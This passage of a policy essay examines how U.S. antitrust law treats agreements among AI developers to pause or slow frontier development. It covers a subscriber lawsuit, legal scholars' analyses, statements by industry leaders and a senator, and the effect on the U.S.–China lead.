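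The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint is that the companies agreed among themselves to slow down. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The complaint therefore depends largely on whether four public statements amount to an agreement.

Felstead explained the legal risk three months before the essay. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. They condemn agreements to limit output almost automatically, without considering the reasons, and a joint pause looks like such an agreement. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, however, there is no agreement to condemn. If each signs a separate contract with an auditor that can trigger pauses, the arrangement is easier to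 defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal pact carries the most risk. Verification and penalties would make it more effective but would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Safety may not be an accepted defence for developers that agree to slow down. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. A court might treat catastrophic risks differently, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. A monopolist avoids this risk because it can slow down without an agreement. The law on agreements therefore makes a voluntary slowdown simplest where the developer faces the fewest checks.

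Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to mediate or to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin work. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An agreed speed limit could protect the leader's position, whatever the leader's motives.

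Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explain when they would weigh a safety agreement's benefits instead of condemning it outright. Better still, Congress could require developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying such a law, and elected representatives would set the pace of development instead of the leading company.

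An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Suppose they are six months behind and both countries' developers normally progress at the same speed. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers didn't, the American lead would be gone in a year. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers rely on American discoveries, since those would also arrive more slowly. Amodei wants to pursue cooperation with China on safety while keeping American limits on chip exports. Those limits would slow Chinese developers whether or not China agreed to cooperate.
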